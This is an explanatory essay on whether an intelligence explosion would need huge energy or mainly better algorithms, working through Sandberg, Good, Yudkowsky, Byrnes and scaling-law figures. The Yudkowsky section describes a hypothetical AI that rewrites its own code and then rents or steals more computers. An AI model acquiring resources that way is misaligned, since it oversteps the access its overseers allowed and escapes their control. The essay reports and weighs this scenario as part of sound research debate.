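# Would an intelligence explosion need vast energy, or mainly better algorithms?

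## The question and the quantities it turns on

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI systems. The idea dates from 1965 and is still a hypothesis. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, was asked at a lecture how much energy this would take, and he responded in a 2015 blog post, *Energy requirements of the singularity*. The post goes through nine things that people mean by a technological singularity. Physical limits rule out some of them, such as infinite growth, because a given mass and volume can hold only so much information. For an intelligence explosion, Sandberg reported an "unclear energy profile" and sketched two scenarios. If superintelligence mostly requires smart insights, the energy needs are modest. If it requires a huge project in the style of deep learning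 (the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data), it would move masses of data around and use a lot of energy.

He left the matter open because nobody knows how complex the code of a superintelligent system would be, or what kind of computational search would find it. The program might be short and need little computation to run, yet take an enormous search to discover. Similarly, a safe's combination is only a few digits long, but a thief who doesn't know it may have to try a million combinations.

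When Sandberg was writing, computing's total energy use looked stable. He estimated that general-purpose computing used about 1 petawatt-hour (1,000 terawatt-hours) a year, out of world electricity production of more than 22 petawatt-hours. Computations per joule were doubling every 1.57 years and the world's computing capacity every 18 months, so the two trends roughly cancelled out. Deep learning accounted for very little of this energy. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, training the speech recogniser that Baidu published in December 2015 drew 7.6 kilowatts, about as much as three electric kettles. Training Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, drew about 110 megawatts.

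### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the original argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still, until human intelligence was far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make.

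Good's premises imply a machine that can design its successor, but they don't quantify how long the design would take, how many experiments it would need, or what resources it would take to build and run the result. They also leave open whether the process speeds up. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, the process continues but slows down. Good thought that to build the first machine, people would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. That is closer to Sandberg's smart insights than to his data project, but it concerns only the first machine.

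In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky recast the explosion in economic terms as "cognitive reinvestment", in which a system uses its intelligence to get more intelligence and the outcome depends on the rate of return. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a distinction that bears more directly on energy. AI systems could improve AI software, meaning algorithms, data and every other gain that needs no extra computing power. They could also design better chips, or use robots to build more chips and chip factories. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting new chip technology into production and making a stock of chips takes many months, and building a factory takes years.

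More chips draw more electricity, unless the new ones are efficient enough to offset the increase in number. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms and data alone drive progress while the stock of chips stays the same, so the maximum power draw stays the same too.

### Power, energy and computation

Power is the rate at which energy is used, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts for ten hours uses one gigawatt-hour of energy. The difference matters because a project can run short of one without running short of the other. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), reports that a shortage of grid connection points has delayed AI companies' data centres. This is a shortage of power at a particular place, regardless of how much energy is available over the year.

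Power figures understate how fast computation has grown. By Epoch AI's figures, training computation rose about 1,100-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 3 in 2025, while power draw rose only 23-fold. Epoch AI says that chips that do more work per joule and longer training runs both hold power down as computation grows. Only the more efficient chips save energy, because a longer run spreads the same energy over more days.

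Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.3. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP. Ostrovsky illustrates the scale by noting that everyone on Earth, each doing one operation per second, would need some 400 million years to do that many.

"Compute" is the usual word for computing power or for the amount of computation done, and it has three uses that matter here:

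- Training compute creates a model. OpenAI spent roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP on training GPT-4.
- Experiment compute tests research ideas before a main training run, as when a laboratory trains twenty small models to choose between two learning methods.
- Inference compute runs a finished model, whether it is answering a chatbot user or working, in many copies, as a researcher.

Training runs account for the smaller part of AI's energy use, though discussion tends to focus on them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, and unreleased models. These figures exclude inference, which used about half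 of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Software progress is the reduction over time in the compute needed for a given capability, due to better algorithms or data. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, does substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad test of exam questions with the same amount of training compute, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the factor by which software progress has reduced the compute needed. If better methods cut the compute needed to a fifth, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 5×10²⁵ FLOP.

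Nobody has measured the rate well. Published estimates for the main phase of training range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The newsletter's best guess, which covers all of training, is about ten times a year, with an 80% interval from two to fifty. On unchanged chips, a tenfold gain means that matching last year's capability takes a tenth of the energy it took then. A developer's energy use may not fall, though, since the developer may prefer to use the same energy to train a better model. Only physical compute uses electricity, so estimating the energy needed for a thousandfold increase in effective compute requires knowing how much of the increase comes from software. The definition also assumes that a new method gives the same saving at every size of training run, which may well be false.

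### From FLOP to terawatt-hours

The conversion is a single division:

energy in joules = FLOP ÷ useful FLOP per joule

The word "useful" is needed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The joules must also include the electricity used by the rest of the server, the network and the cooling.

This example assumes a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run in its records. It also assumes that each chip delivers 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s and accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including other hardware, cooling and electrical losses. The assumed speed is about 40% of the peak for the Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which can reach 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP/s at the usual precision. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Epoch AI has multiplied chip power by 1.82 to account for other hardware, and cites an average multiplier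 of 1.14 for cooling and electrical losses at AI data centres. Together, these give 1.45 kilowatts per chip.

Measurements roughly support this. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), a server with eight H100 chips drew at most 8.4 kilowatts in a stress test, or 1.05 kilowatts per chip, not counting network switches and cooling.

Each chip does 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s at 1,400 watts, or about 2.9×10¹¹ useful FLOP per joule. At that rate, 5×10²⁶ FLOP takes 1.75×10¹⁵ joules, or 0.49 terawatt-hours. It also takes 347 million chip-hours, which is three months on 160,000 chips with an average total draw of about 220 megawatts.

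Epoch AI estimated the energy used to train Grok 4 from chip-hours instead of FLOP. It multiplied 246 million H100-hours by 700 watts, then by 2.03 for other hardware, 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and 0.75 because average draw in training is about three quarters of the peak.

| | Worked case | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5×10²⁶ FLOP | about 5×10²⁶ FLOP |
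| Useful speed per chip | 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s (assumed) | 5.6×10¹⁴ FLOP/s (implied) |
| Chip-hours | 347 million | 246 million |
| Power per chip, all included | 1.4 kW (assumed) | 1.28 kW |
| Energy | 0.49 TWh | 0.31 TWh |

Most of the gap comes from the speed of the chips. Together, Epoch AI's estimates of FLOP and chip-hours imply that the chips ran at 57% of their peak, which is high. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for ordinary training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections, and less for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). xAI may have done some of the work in a lower-precision number format, in which the chips run faster, or one of the estimates may be off. Epoch AI warns that both rest on public statements from xAI, which are often vague. At 15% of peak, with the power per chip unchanged, the worked case would come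 to 1.3 terawatt-hours. The answer is therefore good to within a factor of two or three, which is enough here because even the highest of these figures is little more than a thousandth of what Sandberg thought the world's computers used in a year.

Inference needs its own efficiency figure. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word prompt takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP and 0.6 watt-hours. At the training figure of 2.9×10¹¹ FLOP per joule, the same reply would take about 0.1 watt-hours. Ostrovsky's estimate is higher partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, and partly because chips do less useful work per second in inference than in training.

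### Four questions inside one

"Would an intelligence explosion be energy-intensive?" runs together at least four questions, and a person could consistently give a different answer to each.

Sandberg's unknown search is the search for the methods, and today it takes several times as much energy as the final run. If Grok 4's developers had divided their chip time as OpenAI and MiniMax did, a run of half a terawatt-hour would have been part of a research programme that used roughly two to five terawatt-hours. This estimate is rough because Denain and Wu counted dollars, and a chip waiting for the next experiment costs as much to rent as a busy one but draws less power. Unlike the other uses of energy, the search doesn't have to be repeated in full, because a competitor who learns what worked can skip most of it.

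Training takes additional energy for each new generation of the system. If each round of self-improvement required a new training run the size of the worked case, and took the three months that Forethought allows for one, training would use about two terawatt-hours a year. It would use far less if many rounds needed only light retraining of an existing model. If every round had to be ten times larger than the last, the energy required would soon be impossible to supply.

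An intelligence explosion would also need energy to run the system once it exists. The energy one copy uses is a poor guide to the total, because an explosion needs enough copies, running fast enough, to outdo the human researchers they replace. A system could use little energy per question and still fill every data centre its owners have. The energy per copy also determines how much research a given supply of electricity can support.

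The remaining question is whether a rise in intelligence requires total energy use to grow while it is under way. Ostrovsky observes that larger models and more customers have so far outweighed the savings from better software and hardware, and that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year as a result. This is good evidence of what companies do with savings, but weaker evidence of what a rise in intelligence requires, because the same companies might still have progressed, more slowly, on a constant power supply. Nobody has run that experiment. Sandberg's 2015 guess has the same limitation. He expected life and intelligence to expand into every available niche and use resources as intensively as possible, but this is a prediction about what intelligent beings will want. He also allowed for a "quiet singularity", in which advanced thinking needs very little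 energy.

There are three views on these questions. The first is that a few insights would drive the rise with little energy. Its usual example is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. The second is that machine intelligence comes, and will keep coming, from very large deep-learning projects. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* describes the past in roughly this way: "The story is dominated by scale." The third is that software could improve very quickly on a large but fixed stock of chips. That would need no new power stations, but it would still use a lot of energy. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and running it at full load for a year would use about 17 terawatt-hours, more than thirty times as much as the worked training run.

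## The case for a few insights and modest energy

On this view, machines fall short of superintelligence mainly because nobody knows the right method, and much less because they lack computation. Yudkowsky made the fullest argument for it in 2013, before large language models existed, and Steven Byrnes has defended a version of it since. Both write about computation and research effort rather than electricity, so the energy requirements have to be inferred from their claims.

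### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky borrowed a quantity called k from reactor physics. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and k is the average number that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first working pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count grew that slowly only because a few neutrons come out late, from fission products that take time to break down. With a k of 1.0006 from the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

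For AI, k stands for the return on intelligence used to improve intelligence. If each gain takes exponentially more work than the last, k is below 1 and self-improvement dies out. If AI systems merely join the world economy as extra workers, k is slightly above 1 and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky expects k to be well above 1 for improvements that a system can make without waiting for a new chip factory, such as rewriting its own code or renting more computers.

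He expects a system to prefer these because they compound so often. An investment that grows by 0.1% an hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold once a year. A system with both options would rewrite its code until the gains ran out, and only then wait for chips. The same reasoning applies to power stations, which also take years to build. This implies that a fast explosion would have to run on the existing electricity supply, which might not be enough.

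### From apes to humans

The evidence that k could be large comes from human evolution. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky argues that size can't account for most of the difference in ability, because selection can change an organ's size quickly. If a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, *Homo sapiens* would have evolved much sooner. Most of the change must therefore have been in the brain's algorithms, and five million years of improvements to them didn't require a brain a hundred times larger. This counts against any theory in which each step up in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power.

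He also sees no signs that the improvements became harder to find. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. He concedes that these markers are arbitrary, and that selection for intelligence probably intensified along the way, which would have produced more improvement in the same span of time. He falls back on a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and a population of 500,000, the mutation has about a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the one before, most would have disappeared by chance and progress would have stalled.

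Yudkowsky himself sets out a rival explanation at length. Humans may have outdone chimpanzees mainly because language let them pool knowledge across billions of people and many generations. That would be a one-time gain that an AI couldn't repeat by improving its algorithms. He replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have already crossed every threshold of this kind. This is plausible, but he admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute it. The question matters for energy because, if humans owe most of their advantage to numbers and accumulated knowledge, the machine equivalent is many copies and a lot of data.

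Another part of Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument points towards higher energy use. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere, but the brains of human ancestors grew. He infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, just as people may spend more on lighting when it becomes cheaper. In the one known case of a rise to human intelligence, then, better methods came with a fourfold increase in hardware, though this is much smaller than the 1,100-fold increase in training computation between GPT-3 and Grok 3.

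Evolution also produced an enormous number of organisms before humans appeared. Yudkowsky cites an estimate of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰. He thinks engineers can manage with vastly fewer attempts because they can hold a whole design in mind and foresee its faults. For instance, freely rotating wheels have almost never evolved because half-built versions are useless, but engineers find them easy to design. If he is right, engineers with enough understanding could open Sandberg's safe without trying a million combinations.

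### Hardware overhang

Matching the computing power of the human species would take around a hundred times the world's electricity supply, if each operation in the brain counted as one FLOP. Seven billion people, each with 10¹¹ neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and about 100 firings per second, together perform roughly 10²⁶ operations per second. That many operations would require about 250 billion H100 chips and 350 terawatts.

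Yudkowsky thinks this count is a very poor guide to what an AI would need. Most people aren't scientists, and those who are sleep, spend decades learning what others already know, and pass on their ideas through slow speech. Much of a scientist's brain is not involved even when the scientist is working on a problem. To show how wide the gap can be, he cites Deep Rybka, a chess program that was far stronger than the former world champion Garry Kasparov while running on 2.8 billion operations per second. A crude estimate for one brain is 10¹⁶, over three million times as many. He suspected that the computing power civilisation applies to AI research was within range of what "a moderately well-funded project could simply buy".

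By coincidence, reducing 350 terawatts to the 110 megawatts that trained Grok 3 would also mean dividing by about three million. But brains did not evolve to play chess, and nobody has shown that research allows a saving of that size. Yudkowsky gives no figure for the possible saving in research.

If computers keep improving while the right method is missing, the world builds up machines that could run the method as soon as someone finds it. This is usually called hardware overhang. In one scenario, a project run by a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government gets its AI to make better use of the computers it has, and the AI then rents or steals more. The more computers there already are, the more valuable a discovery is on the day it is made, because a better algorithm helps on every machine that runs it.

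With a hardware overhang, a new method can run on existing chips without new power stations, but its energy use is modest only if it runs well on a small fraction of those chips.

Yudkowsky was least confident about how much extra hardware would help. He wrote that he knew "relatively little" about the returns to size, and allowed that someone might set off an explosion by running a promising AI on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He also wrote that progress in AI had always depended more on software than on hardware. That was a fair reading in 2013, but Epoch AI identifies scale as the main factor in progress since then. This doesn't affect his argument from evolution, but he can no longer rely on the history of AI as evidence.

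### Many small insights

The economist Robin Hanson disputed this picture in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson held that progress comes from many small insights, and that a capable mind consists mostly of accumulated content, such as facts, skills and special-purpose methods. He sympathised with Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, on the theory that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If Hanson is right, a team that discovers a better design still has to build up or buy the content, while everyone else improves too. The search for improvements would then involve a whole industry over many years, and the energy required would be what the industry uses over that time.

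Yudkowsky answered that human ancestors pulled away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements didn't spread to the other species. AI projects in 2013 were similarly isolated, with designs so different that one could rarely use another's improvements. But open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared what they found, which moved him towards taking Hanson's outcome seriously.

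Language models, which learn by predicting text, have partly vindicated both men. A general learning method beat hand-entered knowledge by a wide margin, which favours Yudkowsky. But the method becomes useful only after training on an enormous amount of human writing, and it improved through a long series of changes from many laboratories. One commenter on Byrnes's essay wrote that a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, but that finding it still took many years of research.

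### Byrnes's undiscovered method

Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has made the most specific predictions. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent but a different kind of learning algorithm will. He defines superintelligence as a system that can figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain.

Byrnes cites the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, as evidence that such an algorithm exists. He regards it as a single learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units and starting from random settings. The plan for the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with this same design, unmodified. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that language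 models lack it and compensate with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

He guesses that a system with human-level ability and speed would need about as much computing power as one consumer gaming GPU (the graphics chip in a home computer), both to run and to train from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for the language models of 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, which took 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the new system would take 2×10²² FLOP. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. That would take about 5 megawatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in six months.

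Byrnes also expects that little further research will be needed once the new method does anything impressive. He thinks superintelligence will then be 0 to 30 person-years of work and at most about two years away. He says *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. He expects all this even if AI systems do none of the research, so the rapid rise he describes need not be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. Self-improvement could follow, but he thinks it would only shorten the last part of an already short period. He tentatively expects superintelligence in 5 to 25 years.

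Running the resulting AI could still take a lot of power. A powerful gaming GPU draws about 450 watts, while the brain uses about 20. Byrnes compares the outcome to a million enhanced, high-speed copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. At one GPU each, a million copies would draw 450 megawatts, as much as a very large data centre. Copies larger or faster than a human brain would need more.

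### Why he sets aside the record of language models

Language models have improved steadily with more compute, and many researchers extrapolate from that. Byrnes replies that a curve relating compute to performance describes one kind of algorithm, and a new method would have its own curve. A 2020 paper on scaling laws plotted such curves for transformers, the design behind today's language models, and for an older design called the LSTM, and the curves differed.

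Byrnes also thinks that language models owe their power almost entirely to imitating human text. This produces useful systems early but, in his view, limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would be more like AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but little more to go far beyond it. In July 2026 he added that the many algorithmic improvements in language models over the years, to the extent that they are real, come from the models' dependence on data and compute, so a brain-like method wouldn't need to repeat them.

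The point about curves is logically sound, but it means the record of language models can't show whether the new method would need a lot of compute or only a little. Two designs can also have different curves without a thousandfold difference in the compute they need. The low figure therefore rests on Byrnes's own estimate of how much computation the brain does, which he defends elsewhere.

A comment under *Foom & Doom 1* disputes the order of events, arguing that people will have a poor version of the method before anyone has the complete one. The poor version might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top human experts, and it would run on the large clusters that companies already own. The commenter expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Another comment on the same essay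 puts a human lifetime at very roughly 3×10²³ FLOP, which then cost about $200,000 to run. A thousand lifetimes would be 3×10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Energy at H100 efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's prediction | 2×10²² | 19 MWh |
| One human lifetime (rough) | 3×10²³ | 290 MWh |
| GPT-4 | 2×10²⁵ | 19 GWh |
| Early version, 1,000 lifetimes | 3×10²⁶ | 290 GWh |
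| Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | 490 GWh |

So a person could accept everything Byrnes says about the finished method and still expect the first dangerous system to use as much energy as a leading language model. Byrnes answers that he can't see what would delay the method for years between its first impressive results and superintelligence, and that researchers who got stuck could find the missing details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers. But a technique often works before anyone makes it efficient, and large computing clusters already exist, so the commenter's order of events looks more likely.

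More fundamentally, nobody has shown that such a method works at scale. Byrnes agrees, and says that decades of work and billions of dollars have produced only toy simulations of the cortex. But he points out that good ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did, and that the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved despite a million-dollar prize. A commenter on the essay says that several newer designs, including Mamba and RWKV, match the transformer without substantially beating it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replies that the bottleneck may lie in the overall approach common to these designs.

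*Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* argues that brains are already fairly efficient and that intelligence uses compute in predictable ways. A commenter there takes a middle position, expecting software alone to bring a tenfold to thousandfold improvement before progress must wait for new hardware. Byrnes's thousandfold saving would already reach the top of that range, and in his account it is only what a human-level system needs, with plenty of room left for improvement.

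### A hundred million words

The best evidence for this view seems to come from comparing human and machine learning. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by age 12, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026). At that rate, the total would reach about 170 million by age 20. A leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which is on the order of 100,000 times as much text.

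This shows that a learner can become generally intelligent on very little text. It also seems to show that larger models of the present kind won't close the gap. A comment under *Scaling hypothesis 2* makes this point using DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which fitted a formula to the errors of language models:

error above the minimum = A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. In a well-balanced training run, the two terms are about equal. With unlimited parameters the first term vanishes, so the second can double without loss of performance. D can then fall by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or about 12. That leaves most of a 100,000-fold gap unexplained. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has used the same argument, and one of his readers objects that the formula measures skill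 at predicting the next token, at which people are much worse than language models.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap between people and neural networks comes from unfair comparisons. A person starting a new task already has years of experience and whatever evolution built in, while a new network has neither. The post cites Dubey and colleagues (2018), who altered a simple video game so that objects no longer looked like what they were. When the main visual cues were masked together, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Children also learn words alongside sights, sounds and touch, and if these are counted as tokens, a child's total may match or exceed a language model's.

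Byrnes, commenting on the post, has a good reply to the point about the senses: he estimates that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet people blind from birth are just as capable, except at tasks that need sight. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a similar argument, though it adds that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks. So the amount of sensory data can't be the main explanation. What evolution built in could still be a large part of it, and a machine would have to get that from somewhere.

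Even a real gap in data is weak evidence about energy, because a learner can need less data by doing more computation on each piece. Training an ordinary network takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For a network with 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly one for each synapse in the brain, training once on 170 million words would take 10²³ FLOP, or about 100 megawatt-hours at H100 efficiency. If the network also had to process ten trillion tokens of sight and sound, training would take 6×10²⁷ FLOP and nearly 6 terawatt-hours, twelve times the figure for Grok 4. The same small number of words is therefore compatible with a 60,000-fold range in energy. Neither number is an estimate for the brain, where most neurons are inactive most of the time.

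Some known ways to save data take extra computation, such as going over the same examples repeatedly or practising inside a learned model of the world. The post concludes that most of the mechanisms likely to close the gap would need more total compute than today's leading systems. Byrnes disagrees, but says that data efficiency was never his main reason for expecting low compute.

### Very small networks on ARC puzzles

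In 2025 two very small networks seemed to give this view some experimental support. Both were tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver uses a few pairs of coloured grids to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then applies it to a new grid. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 40.3% with 27 million parameters, compared with 34.5% for o3-mini-high, a much larger OpenAI model. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) then reported 45% with only 7 million parameters, and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Both networks are recursive, meaning that they refine an answer by repeatedly passing their own output through the same few layers.

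In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize, which runs the test, examined the first network. The network scored 32% on puzzles that its developers hadn't seen. The two-level design that gives the model its name contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well. Much of the gain came from the repeated refinement, especially during training. Most of what the network learned was specific to the puzzles it was tested on, since it had trained on their example pairs, and its score on the public set fell only from 41% to 31% when ARC Prize removed all the other training puzzles.

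The result shows that a better procedure can replace a lot of model size on a narrow task. But these networks can't read, write code or do research, so they are weak evidence of how much compute a system that could improve itself would need. The large models have also overtaken them. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that this general-purpose model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, more than twice the best score of either small network.

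## The case for a very large deep-learning project

In AI, general-purpose models have often overtaken small networks built for one kind of puzzle. Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of research in *The Bitter Lesson* and concluded that general methods that can use more computation win in the end, by a large margin. People who hold this view expect the next large rise in machine intelligence to come from bigger training runs, more data and more electricity. If AI systems took over the research, their best discoveries would be new ways to use computation, and they would soon need more of it.

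### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, takes examples from four fields. In chess, the system that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search with special hardware, while most researchers had been trying to build in human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, in programs that combined it with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods beat methods that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with networks that learn their own.

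Sutton's explanation is that the available computation hardly changes over a single research project, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to do better, and for a while it works. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake those that can't. Sutton thinks two kinds of method, search and learning, can use more computation without limit. He also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so developers should build only the methods that find this complexity. This is close to Hanson's view that a capable mind consists mostly of content. But Sutton wants the machine to learn that content, which takes computation, rather than have people type it in, as Cyc's staff did.

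Sutton's argument still leaves a role for insight, since somebody had to invent self-play and the networks that replaced the edge detectors. His claim is about which insights last. Chess also shows that once scale has succeeded, better software can achieve the same ability with less computing power. Massive search succeeded first, and Deep Rybka, Yudkowsky's example, later played far better than Kasparov with little computing power.

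The lesson also concerns the price of computation rather than the electricity it uses. The methods Sutton describes won as computers got cheaper, but AI companies are now also spending more to get computation sooner. By Epoch AI's figures, the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year. Multiplied together, these give roughly the fivefold annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, falling prices account for about a quarter of that growth and extra spending for the rest. The extra spending pays for more chips running for longer, which use more energy.

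### What a tenfold increase in compute buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on the benefit of scale. They trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on as many as 23 billion tokens, and measured the loss of each. Loss is a penalty for poor prediction: the average, over a test text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. With the model size and the amount of data well chosen, the loss L fell as a power of the training compute C:

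L ∝ C^(−0.050)

Ten times the compute therefore reduces the loss by 11%, since 10^(−0.050) is 0.89. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. The design of the network mattered much less. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

DeepMind refined the law with its Chinchilla formula, using more than 400 models. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit and found it wrong, mainly because DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. From 240 data points that they recovered from a published chart, they obtained:

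L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.8172 is the part of the loss that no amount of scale would remove. The correction slightly strengthens the argument from children's learning, because with the new exponent a model with unlimited parameters would need about a seventh of the data, compared with a twelfth under the original fit.

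Chinchilla is a convenient starting point. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which at 6 FLOP per parameter per token is 5.9×10²³ FLOP. The table divides each increase in compute equally between parameters and data.

| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
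| Energy at H100 efficiency | 0.57 GWh | 5.7 GWh | 57 GWh |
| Loss | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.886 |
| Loss above the floor | 0.157 | 0.104 | 0.069 |
| Typical probability given to the right token | 13.9% | 14.6% | 15.2% |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 2.7%, and lowers the part above the floor by a third. The next one takes ten times the energy and removes a third of what remains above the floor. The typical probability, which is a geometric mean, would be 16.2% at the floor. Kaplan and colleagues found a larger drop because their law has no floor and their models were small. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the corrected formula gives a drop of 9.5%, close to their 11%.

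These returns may be better than they look, because loss is averaged over every token, and most tokens are either easy or impossible to predict. A small improvement in the average can include better predictions of the few tokens that require a model to follow an argument or work out a sum. OpenAI historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). By the formula, an increase of that size removes more than half of the loss above the floor, and users could easily tell GPT-4 from GPT-3. But the formula predicts only loss, not how far loss must fall before a model can do AI research.

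Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, but the Chinchilla study later recommended increasing parameters and data at the same rate. Researchers still use the same general form of these laws, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the Chinchilla method of fitting it remains "widely used". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local description because the slope differs from one range of experiments to another. That caution applies to the table, since even Chinchilla is outside the range of models used to fit the formula, which had up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens.

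GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, provided a test at a much larger scale. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compares it with eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released all eight within eight months in 2024, so differences in method probably explain little of the difference between them. The post uses the Llama models to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with the compute used in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and it scored on or above the trend estimated from the Llama models, though it is only one model.

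### Training runs and data centres

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. The leading models now take roughly 10,000 times as much compute to train as those of 2020. The largest run with a published estimate is still Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 1.5×10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but marks the figure as speculative and gives a range of 5×10²⁵ to 2×10²⁶.

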